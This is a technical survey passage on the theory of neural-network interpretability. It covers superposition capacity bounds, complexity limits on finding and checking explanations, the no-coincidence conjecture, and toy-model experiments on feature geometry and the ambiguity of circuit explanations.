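Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bound on the number of neurons needed to compute in superposition. In their problem, a network of a given architecture must compute the ANDs of m′ pairs of features in the order listed, and different lists require different weights. This takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons.

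The proof counts functions. A set of m′ pairs can appear in m′! orders, and each order defines a different function, so each needs its own weight setting. B bits can distinguish only 2ᴮ settings, which means that

B ≥ log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂ m′

For 1,000 ANDs, log₂(m′!) is about 8,500 bits. If each weight has a constant number of bits, the number of weights must also grow at least as fast as m′ log m′. A network made of a constant number of n × n matrices has on the order of n² weights, so n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). This means n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 4,096 neurons, n²/log₂ n is about 1.4 million, but the constant factor in the bound is unknown. By comparison, about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions with overlaps below 0.2 fit in 4,096 dimensions.

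Allowing some wrong answers hardly changes the bound. Adler and Shavit test the network on one input per pair, with only that pair active. They consider a collection of orders in which any two disagree on more than twice the permitted share of these inputs, so the order the network was meant to compute can still be recovered from its answers, as in an error-correcting code. If a network for 1,000 ANDs may be wrong on 10% of these inputs, most orders in the collection still need about 6,600 bits.

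The order of the list matters more. Order is often arbitrary inside a network, since hidden neurons can trade places. If only the set of ANDs matters, the bound without errors falls to about

m′ log₂( m(m − 1) / (2m′) )

bits. For a million ANDs out of the roughly 50 million pairs of 10,000 features, this is 5.6 million bits, compared with 18.5 million for an ordered list. When the network may make errors, the bound for unordered outputs is only proportional to m′. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest results may overstate the limits for tasks where order is irrelevant.

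A particular network can compute more than n²/log n features if they follow a regular pattern. For example, Hänni and colleagues compute all m(m − 1)/2 pairwise ANDs with fewer than m neurons. This doesn't violate the limit, because the counting argument concerns a network that must be able to handle every possible list, and "all pairs" is a single function. The readout vectors, which Hänni and colleagues do not count, would contain the information about which ANDs come in which order.

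Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to their bound. These networks compute any list of m′ ANDs without error, using a constant number of layers and on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons. For a million ANDs, this is about 4.5 times the lower bound, ignoring constant factors. When each input feature appears in few ANDs, the construction assigns every AND a random group of neurons, called a channel, and sends both of its inputs there. The network subtracts 1 from each neuron's input, applies a ReLU and averages the results over the channel. A threshold then removes interference from overlapping channels. Features that appear in many ANDs would cause too much interference, so the construction handles them separately, partly with random codes for each input like those of Hänni and colleagues. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the nearly quadratic capacity of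 these networks to the threshold after each stage.

Sparsity is essential here too. Adler and Shavit's basic construction assumes that at most two features are active. Allowing v active features multiplies the number of neurons by about v2ᵛ log m, and v2ᵛ is already 10,240 for ten features. If v is unlimited, a single layer that computes the ANDs with noticeably fewer neurons than ANDs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a widely used conjecture that finding two perpendicular vectors in a long list takes roughly as much time as checking every pair.

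More recent work has begun to determine the constants. *The Ball and the Box* gives sharp thresholds for the number of dimensions needed to read all pairwise ANDs reliably, assuming random directions and random sparse inputs. The thresholds count only the dimensions of the shared vector, not the readout units, of which there is one per AND. Keeping the average number of wrong outputs small can take more dimensions than making all outputs correct with high probability, because ANDs that share a feature also share its interference, so a rare bad case produces many errors at once and raises the average.

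### Consequences for describing a network

In the example with 10,000 neurons, suppose there are also 10,000 features. Each neuron then receives about 500 of them and switches on when at least two are active. This description of the neuron is correct, but it explains almost nothing of what the network computes. The AND of features A and B can be read only by averaging about 25 neurons, each of which also contributes to more than 100,000 other ANDs. Removing one neuron changes the reading by at most a few percent. The computation has a simple description, but not in terms of individual neurons.

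Someone with only the weights might not recognise the channels in Adler and Shavit's networks either. The matrices that define the channels have a row or column for every feature, but the finished network contains only n × n products of these matrices. Recovering the channels means factorising the products without knowing the features. Adler and Shavit report that a later study found such channels in small trained networks.

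The counting argument also limits how short a description can be, whether it consists of weights, English sentences or a computer program, because m′! different functions need m′! different descriptions. For most ordered lists of a million ANDs, a complete description takes at least about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. Adler and Shavit's networks have on the order of m′ log² m′ parameters with a constant average number of bits each, so the best description of a typical list could be shorter than the weights by at most a factor of order log m′, which is about 20 here. Such a description could still be easy to use, since each AND takes up only one line and a reader could look up the relevant lines.

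However, "most lists" includes every arbitrary combination of features, and the features in language are not arbitrary. A regular list, such as all-pairs AND, can have a very short description. Nobody knows where trained networks lie between these extremes. The theorem also applies to the range of functions an architecture must be able to compute, before training selects one of them.

The constructions apply less directly to trained networks than the lower bound does. They assume Boolean features, only a few of which are active at once, use weights chosen by hand or drawn at random, and are designed to give correct answers on all or nearly all permitted inputs. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and say their whole view of computation could turn out to be confused. These are also existence proofs, so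 training may not find such weights. Training for low average loss also lets a network make errors on rare combinations of features that the constructions must handle correctly.

Hänni and colleagues nevertheless estimate that a layer with d dimensions can store and compute with about d² features, up to logarithmic factors, and suggest that the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders should grow at the same rate. For 4,096 dimensions, d² is about 16.8 million, while a dictionary of 16,384 directions has only four per dimension. If the estimate is close to what trained networks do, a dictionary of that size would miss most of their features, even if it reconstructed the activations well.

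## Theorems on the length of a description and the cost of finding it

Counting arguments like Adler and Shavit's limit how short the descriptions of most functions in a large collection can be. The usual measure for a single object is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program prints it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record, because there are too few short programs to produce more than a small fraction of the possible records. Fewer than one string of bits in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

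The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits. No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, but the length of any program that produces a string is an upper bound on that string's complexity.

### A limit on complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet four conditions at once: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, and do not define interpretability. For example, a model's code and weights explain it completely, but the weights of a small language model, 7 billion of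 them at 8 bits each, take up 56 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person can read about 4 billion bits of English a year, so reading the weights would take 14 years without a break.

Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the system gives output y for input x, and let ℓ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how it responds to x. The theorem is

ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) − log₂ Q(y | x) ≥ C(y | x) + c

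where C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y, and c is a constant that does not depend on the system. The term −log₂ Q(y | x) measures performance and is small if the system gives the right answer a high probability.

The inequality holds because the explanation can serve as part of a program for y. A computer can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, and a standard code then identifies y with about −log₂ Q(y | x) further bits. The logarithm of ℓ accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. If the shortest program for an answer has 5,000 bits and the system gives that answer a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the explanation must have at least about 4,000 bits, ignoring the constant.

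The bound is weak for a single answer. A program can just contain the answer itself, so neither C(y | x) nor the minimum length of the explanation is ever much larger than the answer. The bound is stronger for an explanation of the whole system, when x is a long list of questions and y is the list of answers. A system that correctly answers ten million unrelated yes-or-no questions with near certainty needs an explanation of about ten million bits, provided no shorter program produces the answers. But if the answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, the bound sets no minimum length, because the best possible system gives each outcome a probability of ½, which can be explained in one line.

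A completely faithful explanation determines every output probability to any desired precision. The theorem gives no minimum length for an explanation that is right 99.9% of the time, and Suzuki and Wang leave this question to future work. They conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. This assumption is sensible for chatbots, but an incomplete explanation can be anything from nearly exact to useless. They also grant that nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is, so the claim that language is complex enough for the theorem to matter is a hypothesis.

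They also acknowledge that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. For example, a training script of a few pages, together with the random seed, reproduces all the weights of the modular-addition transformer, as long as the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. The script is a short, exact description of the transformer, but it does not explain how the transformer adds. A short description therefore does not guarantee that anybody can understand a network, although a network cannot have a short explanation if its shortest description is long.

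Gauderis and colleagues proved that the shortest encoding of an explanation is at most as long as three descriptions combined: one of how the network's components are connected, one of what each kind of component computes, and one of how to translate those computations into the reader's terms. The bound holds because someone with all three descriptions can derive the explanation from them.

For example, the flattened version of the folding network can be rewritten as ten copies of one two-neuron component. Such a rewrite lowers the bound if it reduces the part due to connections and components by more than it increases the part due to translation. Researchers can measure only the reduction, because the part due to translation depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues also note that their measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power.

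### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theorists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that are tractable in this sense. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a given logical formula true, is in NP. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and an NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

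For problems in coNP, a "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. For example, one counterexample refutes the claim that a formula is true for all values of its variables. The class Σ₂ᵖ, one level higher, contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", where even checking a proposed choice may be a coNP problem. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions.

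In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used these classes to compare decision trees, linear models and multilayer ReLU networks. All inputs and outputs are bits, and each question is about a single decision by a model.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
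| Do these particular inputs guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there any set of at most k inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first three questions are easy for linear models because each input contributes separately to the total. To check whether k changes can reverse a decision, one changes the k inputs that contribute most to it and sees whether it reverses. Counting is hard even for linear models, but a fast algorithm can approximate the count to any accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for multilayer networks.

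Multilayer networks are harder because they can implement any logical formula. The neuron σ(1 − x) computes NOT, and σ(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes the AND of n bits. A method that answered the questions in the table for every network would therefore also answer them for every formula.

These results hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues used a finer classification to show that the first question in the table is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, if the weights have few digits and a further conjecture holds.

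Combining a few simple models can also make explanation hard. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, proved that explaining the joint decision of just two linear models is intractable, while several kinds of explanation stay tractable for a small number of decision trees. For example, if one linear model tests whether a weighted sum is at least T and the other tests whether it is at most T, both tests pass only if the sum is exactly T. Finding inputs that produce an exact total is an NP-complete problem.

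### Finding circuits

These questions are about inputs and outputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about a network's neurons. One of their problems is:

*Given a multilayer network M, an input x and a number u, find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on x as M does, or report that there is none.*

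The circuit runs with all other neurons deleted. In the first XOR network, the neuron a₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂) by itself produces the correct output of 1 for the input (0, 1). For (1, 1) it would produce 2, so the circuit also needs the second neuron.

Finding a circuit is NP-hard, although checking a proposed one takes only a single run. Some NP-hard problems become manageable when a certain quantity is small, because the running time is exponential only in that quantity. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the number of layers is not such a quantity for circuit finding, so the problem remains hard even in shallow networks.

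Finding a circuit that matches M on every input is a more ambitious goal. This problem has the form that defines Σ₂ᵖ, in which one chooses a circuit and then checks that it agrees with M on all 2ⁿ inputs. Adolfi and colleagues proved that local queries, which concern known inputs, differ in complexity from global queries, which concern all inputs.

They also showed that, for many hard versions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest size, in percentage terms, as the user wants. Under standard assumptions, algorithms that use randomness or may fail on a few cases do not solve the problem either. These results do not by themselves rule out an algorithm that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice the smallest size.

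A more modest version is tractable:

*Given M and x, find a circuit that gives the same output on x as M does, together with one neuron in it whose removal changes that output.*

Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. A simple way to find one is to list the neurons in any order and delete them from the start. The output is right with none deleted and, unless the task is trivial, wrong with all deleted. So at some point, deleting one more neuron must turn a right output into a wrong one. Running the network with half the list deleted identifies a half that contains such a neuron, and repeating this finds one among 4,096 neurons in 12 runs.

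The circuit may still contain thousands of superfluous neurons, and taking the neurons in a different order can give a different circuit. Repeatedly going through the neurons and deleting each one whose removal leaves the output unchanged takes at most about 8.4 million runs for 4,096 neurons. Even then, two neurons whose contributions cancel can both survive, because removing either one alone changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues believe that quasi-minimality, together with the gap between local and global queries, explains why some circuits look faithful in experiments but turn out not to be.

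Some of the hard problems are only NP-complete, so researchers can translate them into well-studied problems such as satisfiability and use existing solvers.

### Proving that a part is unnecessary

Describing a network by a circuit implies that the rest of the network is unnecessary. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied such claims about a system's inputs. Keeping an input is always safe, but removing it is safe only if every two permitted cases that differ in that input alone require the same decision. Simas proved that checking this for one input is coNP-complete when a logic circuit defines the system, even with only two possible decisions. If some combinations of inputs cannot occur, there may be several smallest sufficient sets of inputs, and deciding whether a sufficient set of at most a given size exists becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

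Simas also tested a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with one of four brightness values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all of the tree's predictions on the 510 distinct test inputs, but 15 were necessary on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas found two inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions. Many of the possible combinations do not look like handwriting, so the relevant number depends on the inputs the classifier will receive.

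The tree has 121 leaves, each giving one prediction for a box-shaped set of inputs, so comparing the leaves in pairs was enough for a complete check. The parity network from the first section allows a similar shortcut, because its formula depends only on the number of ones in the input. A trained network does not come with such a structure, and Simas's running times do not include the time needed to find one.

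### Worst cases and trained networks

A hardness theorem implies that no fast algorithm works for all networks of a certain kind, but it doesn't apply to any single network. The proof needs only some of the networks to be hard, typically ones with a logical puzzle built into their weights. Trained networks may be easier. Satisfiability is NP-complete too, yet modern solvers routinely handle industrial problems with very large numbers of variables.

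Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. Adolfi and colleagues defend this focus, arguing that too little is known about interpretability problems to justify narrower assumptions. They also note that current methods often find conflicting or unfaithful circuits, and take this as a sign that real cases are hard too. This is weak evidence, because a poor method can also fail on an easy problem.

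Exact searches for the smallest circuits in trained networks of increasing size would be more informative. If the search time grew as fast as it does for networks with built-in puzzles, the theorems would describe practice fairly well. If it grew slowly, researchers could look for the property of trained networks that keeps the search fast and try to prove that the problem is tractable for every network with that property. However, exact searches may be feasible only for small networks, which may not resemble large ones. Results from cryptography suggest that someone can deliberately hide structure in a network so that no efficient method detects it, but training is not normally designed to hide anything.

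### The no-coincidence conjecture

Even if explanations are hard to find, it would be useful to know that they exist and can be checked. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, has proposed a conjecture about this. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, although the only proof depends on unproved hypotheses.

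Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) makes the idea precise for reversible circuits. These logic circuits map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings and never give two inputs the same output. Let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random output ends that way with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a random circuit should have about 2ⁿ exceptions to P. For n = 10 that is 1,024 exceptions, and the probability of having none is less than 10⁻⁴⁴⁰. A circuit with property P is therefore an outrageous coincidence unless its structure prevents the exceptions.

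The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checking algorithm that receives a circuit and a string of advice, and that meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the algorithm accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as the explanation. It is weaker than a proof, because the algorithm may accept some circuits that do not have property P. Requiring a proof would probably be too strict, since P is a claim about exponentially many inputs and there is no reason to expect all such claims to have short proofs. The second condition rules out an algorithm that accepts every circuit.

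The computational no-coincidence conjecture is about reversible circuits, so neural networks need their own version. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed using very wide networks with random weights as the baseline. Calculating how surprising a property is requires the outputs for different inputs to be nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, with a natural choice of settings, this happens exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution.

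ReLU fails this test because its average is about 0.4. Its outputs are never negative, so after one wide random layer without biases, two inputs at right angles have activations only about 71 degrees apart. Further layers bring them closer. Subtracting the average from ReLU keeps them at right angles. If a version of the conjecture holds for such networks, then a sufficiently surprising property, such as never producing a certain kind of output, would always have an explanation that a computer could check.

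Dunbar and Aaronson still treated the conjecture as open in October 2025. There is little evidence for it. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small circuits with property P, they had obvious structure that explained why, but the conjecture is about large circuits, which might not have such structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker version implies an arbitrarily stronger one, so refuting the stronger version would count against the weaker one or the assumption. According to Jacob Hilton, ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had property P, because having P would then not be a coincidence. He considers this very unlikely.

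It would be difficult to refute the conjecture with a specific circuit, because we would first have to know that the circuit has property P, and our reason for believing so might itself serve as advice. Neyman points out that someone could instead show that every checking algorithm misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

If the conjecture is true, suitable advice exists, but finding it could take exponential time, and a person might not be able to understand it. *A computational no-coincidence principle* says that ARC's confidence in its overall research programme partly depends on the conjecture, but that ARC had not worked on it directly for some time. According to the summary of a talk on *Low probability estimation*, ARC has since turned to multilayer networks with random weights and to another conjecture, the "matching sampling principle". This principle holds that if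 random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

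## Experiments on small networks with planted features and enumerable circuits

When researchers propose a description of a language model, they have no correct answer to compare it with. They avoid this problem with two kinds of small experiment. In one, they choose the features and generate the training data from them. In the other, they train networks so small that a computer can check every possible circuit.

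### Planted features

In 2022, many researchers suspected that networks store features in superposition, but nobody had clearly demonstrated it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, designed a network in which it would be easy to see. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n, and the same matrix then rebuilds it:

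x′ = σ(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, weights the squared error in that feature.

Without σ, such a network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest. With σ, the result depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions on five features of different importance. When the features were dense, the networks kept two at right angles and dropped three. At 80% sparsity, they stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five.

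The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why. The network can drop the second feature with W = (1, 0), or store both with W = (1, −1). In the second solution, the outputs are σ(x₁ − x₂) and σ(x₂ − x₁) if the biases are zero. They are exact when only one feature is active, and when both are active, each is wrong by the smaller of the two values. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let the importances be 1 and r, with r at most 1. The average losses are

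dropping: r(p/3 − p²/4)

superposing: (1 + r)p²/6

so superposing is better when p is less than 4r/(2 + 5r). If the features are equally important, this threshold is about 57%. If the second is a tenth as important, it is 16%. Elhage and colleagues found that the best weights jump from one solution to the other at such a threshold, both in their calculations and in trained networks.

### The pentagon

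With five equally important, sparse features in two dimensions, the directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is cos 72° = 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.81.

If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readings of the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero without changing the correct one. A bias of −0.31 would remove the two readings of 0.31, but it would also reduce the correct reading to 0.69. Lengthening each direction to a squared length of 1.45 and using a bias of −0.45 corrects this, and the readings after the ReLU become 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

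| Active features (value 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network's output omits both active features and includes one that is absent. At 90% sparsity, only about 8% of inputs have two or more active features, so such mistakes are rare enough to be worth accepting. The bias also makes a feature that is active on its own disappear from the output if its value is below 0.31. Elhage and colleagues report that training produces a compromise, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

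In larger networks, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra, each group having its own perpendicular subspace. Elhage and colleagues thought this looked almost too elegant to be true, and that it might be partly peculiar to their model.

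The vector h has no preferred basis, so these networks cannot show when single neurons represent single features. A version with a ReLU in the hidden layer can, and Elhage and colleagues trained one with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active at most 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. The architecture was the same throughout, so whether the neurons could be read individually depended on the data. However, these results come from the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting.

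Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the original model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of similar length and one with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Wider networks gradually stored more features, and wide enough ones stored all of them. According to their approximate theory, which matches the experiments well, a network stores them all once its width is of order k log(n/k) for n features with k active on average, the same order as for compressed sensing. Here that is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. If features differ in frequency, the network drops the rarest first. A complete list of the features in a layer may therefore omit some that matter for the task but that the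 network never stored.

### Features that occur together

These experiments mostly used independent features, but words and concepts often occur together. Elhage and colleagues also tested some correlated features. Their networks tended to store these at right angles when there was enough room, side by side when there was less, and merged into one when there was less still.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same architecture with known planted features, but the correlations between those features come from real text. The features are the 10,000 most common words in Wikipedia, excluding words such as "the", and each input records which of them occur in a passage.

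They found that interference can help. Suppose two words always occur together, and the network stores both in one dimension with weight 0.71. When they occur, h is 1.41 and each word's output is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, half of which comes from the other word. In the trained networks, "December" similarly contributes to the output for "Christmas". The twelve months form a circle because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. If all the months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel.

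For example, the network reconstructs the word "Beatles" moderately well in real passages but hardly at all when it is the only active word. In 81% of the test passages that contain it, the other words improve its reconstruction. A researcher who tested each feature separately would wrongly conclude that the network had not stored "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative bias are still useful because they suppress "Beatles" when related words appear without it.

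Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, makes helpful interference more common. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about the number of features. Projecting correlated features onto m shared dimensions requires squared weights that add up to only m. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 with filtering and 1,000 with projection. Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of when each mechanism dominates, and they acknowledge that lists of words are much simpler than a language model's representations.

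Features can also form a circle or a map in the activations because the network needs their coordinates for its task. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell in which direction one American city lies from another, which requires the cities' coordinates. A linear function could recover these coordinates from the cities' vectors, even though every pair of cities occurred together equally often. Keeping only the directions that encode the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions lowered it to 22%. The shape alone does not show why a network has such an arrangement, but comparing it with how often the features occur together can help.

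### Describing the whole arrangement

The matrix WᵀW lists the overlap between each pair of features. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose studying the frame operator F = WWᵀ instead, which stays the same when the features are reordered. In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. If all directions have length 1, F is a diagonal matrix with entries 3/2, 3/2 and 2. These entries are its eigenvalues, the factors by which F stretches vectors in the plane and along the third axis. The reciprocal of each eigenvalue is the fraction of a dimension per feature, which is 2/3 for rock, paper and scissors and 1/2 for heads and tails. For the pentagon, F stretches every vector by 5/2, which again gives 2/5.

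The eigenvalues alone do not determine the shape. A triangle plus two perpendicular directions in the same plane also has F equal to 5/2 times the identity. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add a classification by symmetry. They prove, for the toy model only, that when the features use all the available capacity, each feature lies in a single eigenspace of F, a subspace that F stretches by one factor. Researchers can compute the eigenvalues of any weight matrix, but they do not know a language model's true matrix W from features to activations, so they have to estimate it first.

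### A dispute about computing in superposition

A network can store features without computing anything new from them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a small trained network that appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons. It receives 100 features, mostly zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and has to compute σ(xᵢ) for each using 50 neurons. The output must also include the features themselves, which a connection that bypasses the neurons supplies. One neuron can compute one σ(xᵢ) exactly, so the obvious solution is to handle 50 features and ignore the rest. The trained network achieved a lower loss than this solution on sparse inputs. The paper called this "compressed computation" and suggested that it might differ from computation in superposition, because it seemed to depend less on sparsity.

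A blog post, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), argued that the improvement had another cause, and Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) published the argument as a paper under the same title. The network first turns the features into random directions in 1,000 dimensions, which typically overlap by about 0.03. The direct connection therefore returns each feature mixed with small amounts of the others. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting this mixture, so a low loss does not show that they compute all 100 functions. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to training the neurons to produce

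y = σ(x) + Mx

where the matrix M comes from the overlaps. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with M also returned to the obvious solution's loss as soon as they continued its training without M. These tests are convincing about the source of the improvement, although Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the trained network works.

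In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the direct connection, which also removed the mixture, and changed the loss from the squared error to the fourth power of the error. Higher powers give large errors more weight. An error of 1 on half the features and 0 on the rest has a mean square of 0.5, while an error of 0.8 on every feature has a mean square of 0.64. The mean fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.41, so the order reverses. When trained on squared error, their network computed only half the features. With the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution.

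Each feature in the network has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that switch on when the feature is positive. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. To test this description, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature to the neurons in another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output.

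They also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one weight for connections within a codeword, one for all other connections, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's, or 1.12 times with codewords they designed themselves. The general scheme therefore explains most of the performance, while the particular codewords seem to be an accident of training.

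This experiment is much better evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but its result depends on the loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that squared error already produces sharing when a network only has to store features. Language models are trained on neither squared error nor the fourth power of the error, so the experiment does not show how much they compute in superposition.

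### Listing every explanation

In these experiments, researchers know the features but still have to discover how the network uses them. Méloux and colleagues instead used a network small enough that they could test every candidate description. They trained the XOR network from the first section, which has two hidden layers of three neurons each, on bits with a little random noise, then searched for explanations in two directions.

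The first search started with circuits. In each of the 85 perfect circuits (those with zero error), the researchers tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate by choosing a threshold that separates activations meaning 0 from those meaning 1. This produced 45,543 descriptions in total.

In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started with algorithms. For a given logical formula, they looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values, and applied the replacement test described in the section on unique representations. They tried only two formulas and found 159 placements of these values that passed, with at least one for each formula. Each value had to correspond to simple ranges of activations, which made the test far harder to pass than if arbitrary nonlinear maps had been allowed.

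A second XOR network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations in total. One of these circuits has 24 interpretations. In half of them, the first neuron computes NAND ("not both") and the second computes NOR ("neither"), and in the other half the roles are reversed. Both interpretations work because each neuron has three levels of activation, for inputs with no 1s, one 1 or two 1s. A low threshold turns these levels into NAND, and a high threshold turns them into NOR. So at least some of the ambiguity comes from requiring each neuron to be described as a true-or-false function. "This neuron's activation decreases with the number of 1s" describes both neurons and needs no threshold. Méloux and colleagues did not count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a different interpretation, but many of the interpretations may still be more alike than the totals suggest.

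As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

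### Whether one explanation is needed

One response Méloux and colleagues consider is to accept several explanations when the aim is only to predict or control the network. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations is reasonable if they agree on every case of interest. It is riskier for predicting how the network will behave on new inputs, where explanations that agreed on all the tests can differ.

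The other response is to set stricter requirements for explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for any part it leaves out. They also recommend testing explanations against several criteria at once. None of their experiments shows that these requirements would leave exactly one explanation.

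They tried to approach realistic conditions with a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It has two wide layers of 128 neurons, followed by a narrow part made up of three layers of three neurons and an output. The narrow part alone contains 3,209 perfect circuits, each of which can be combined with all of the wide part. But the narrow part has only 21 connections, hardly more than the XOR network's 18. The result shows that ambiguity can persist with more complicated data, but it doesn't show how much ambiguity there is in wide layers.

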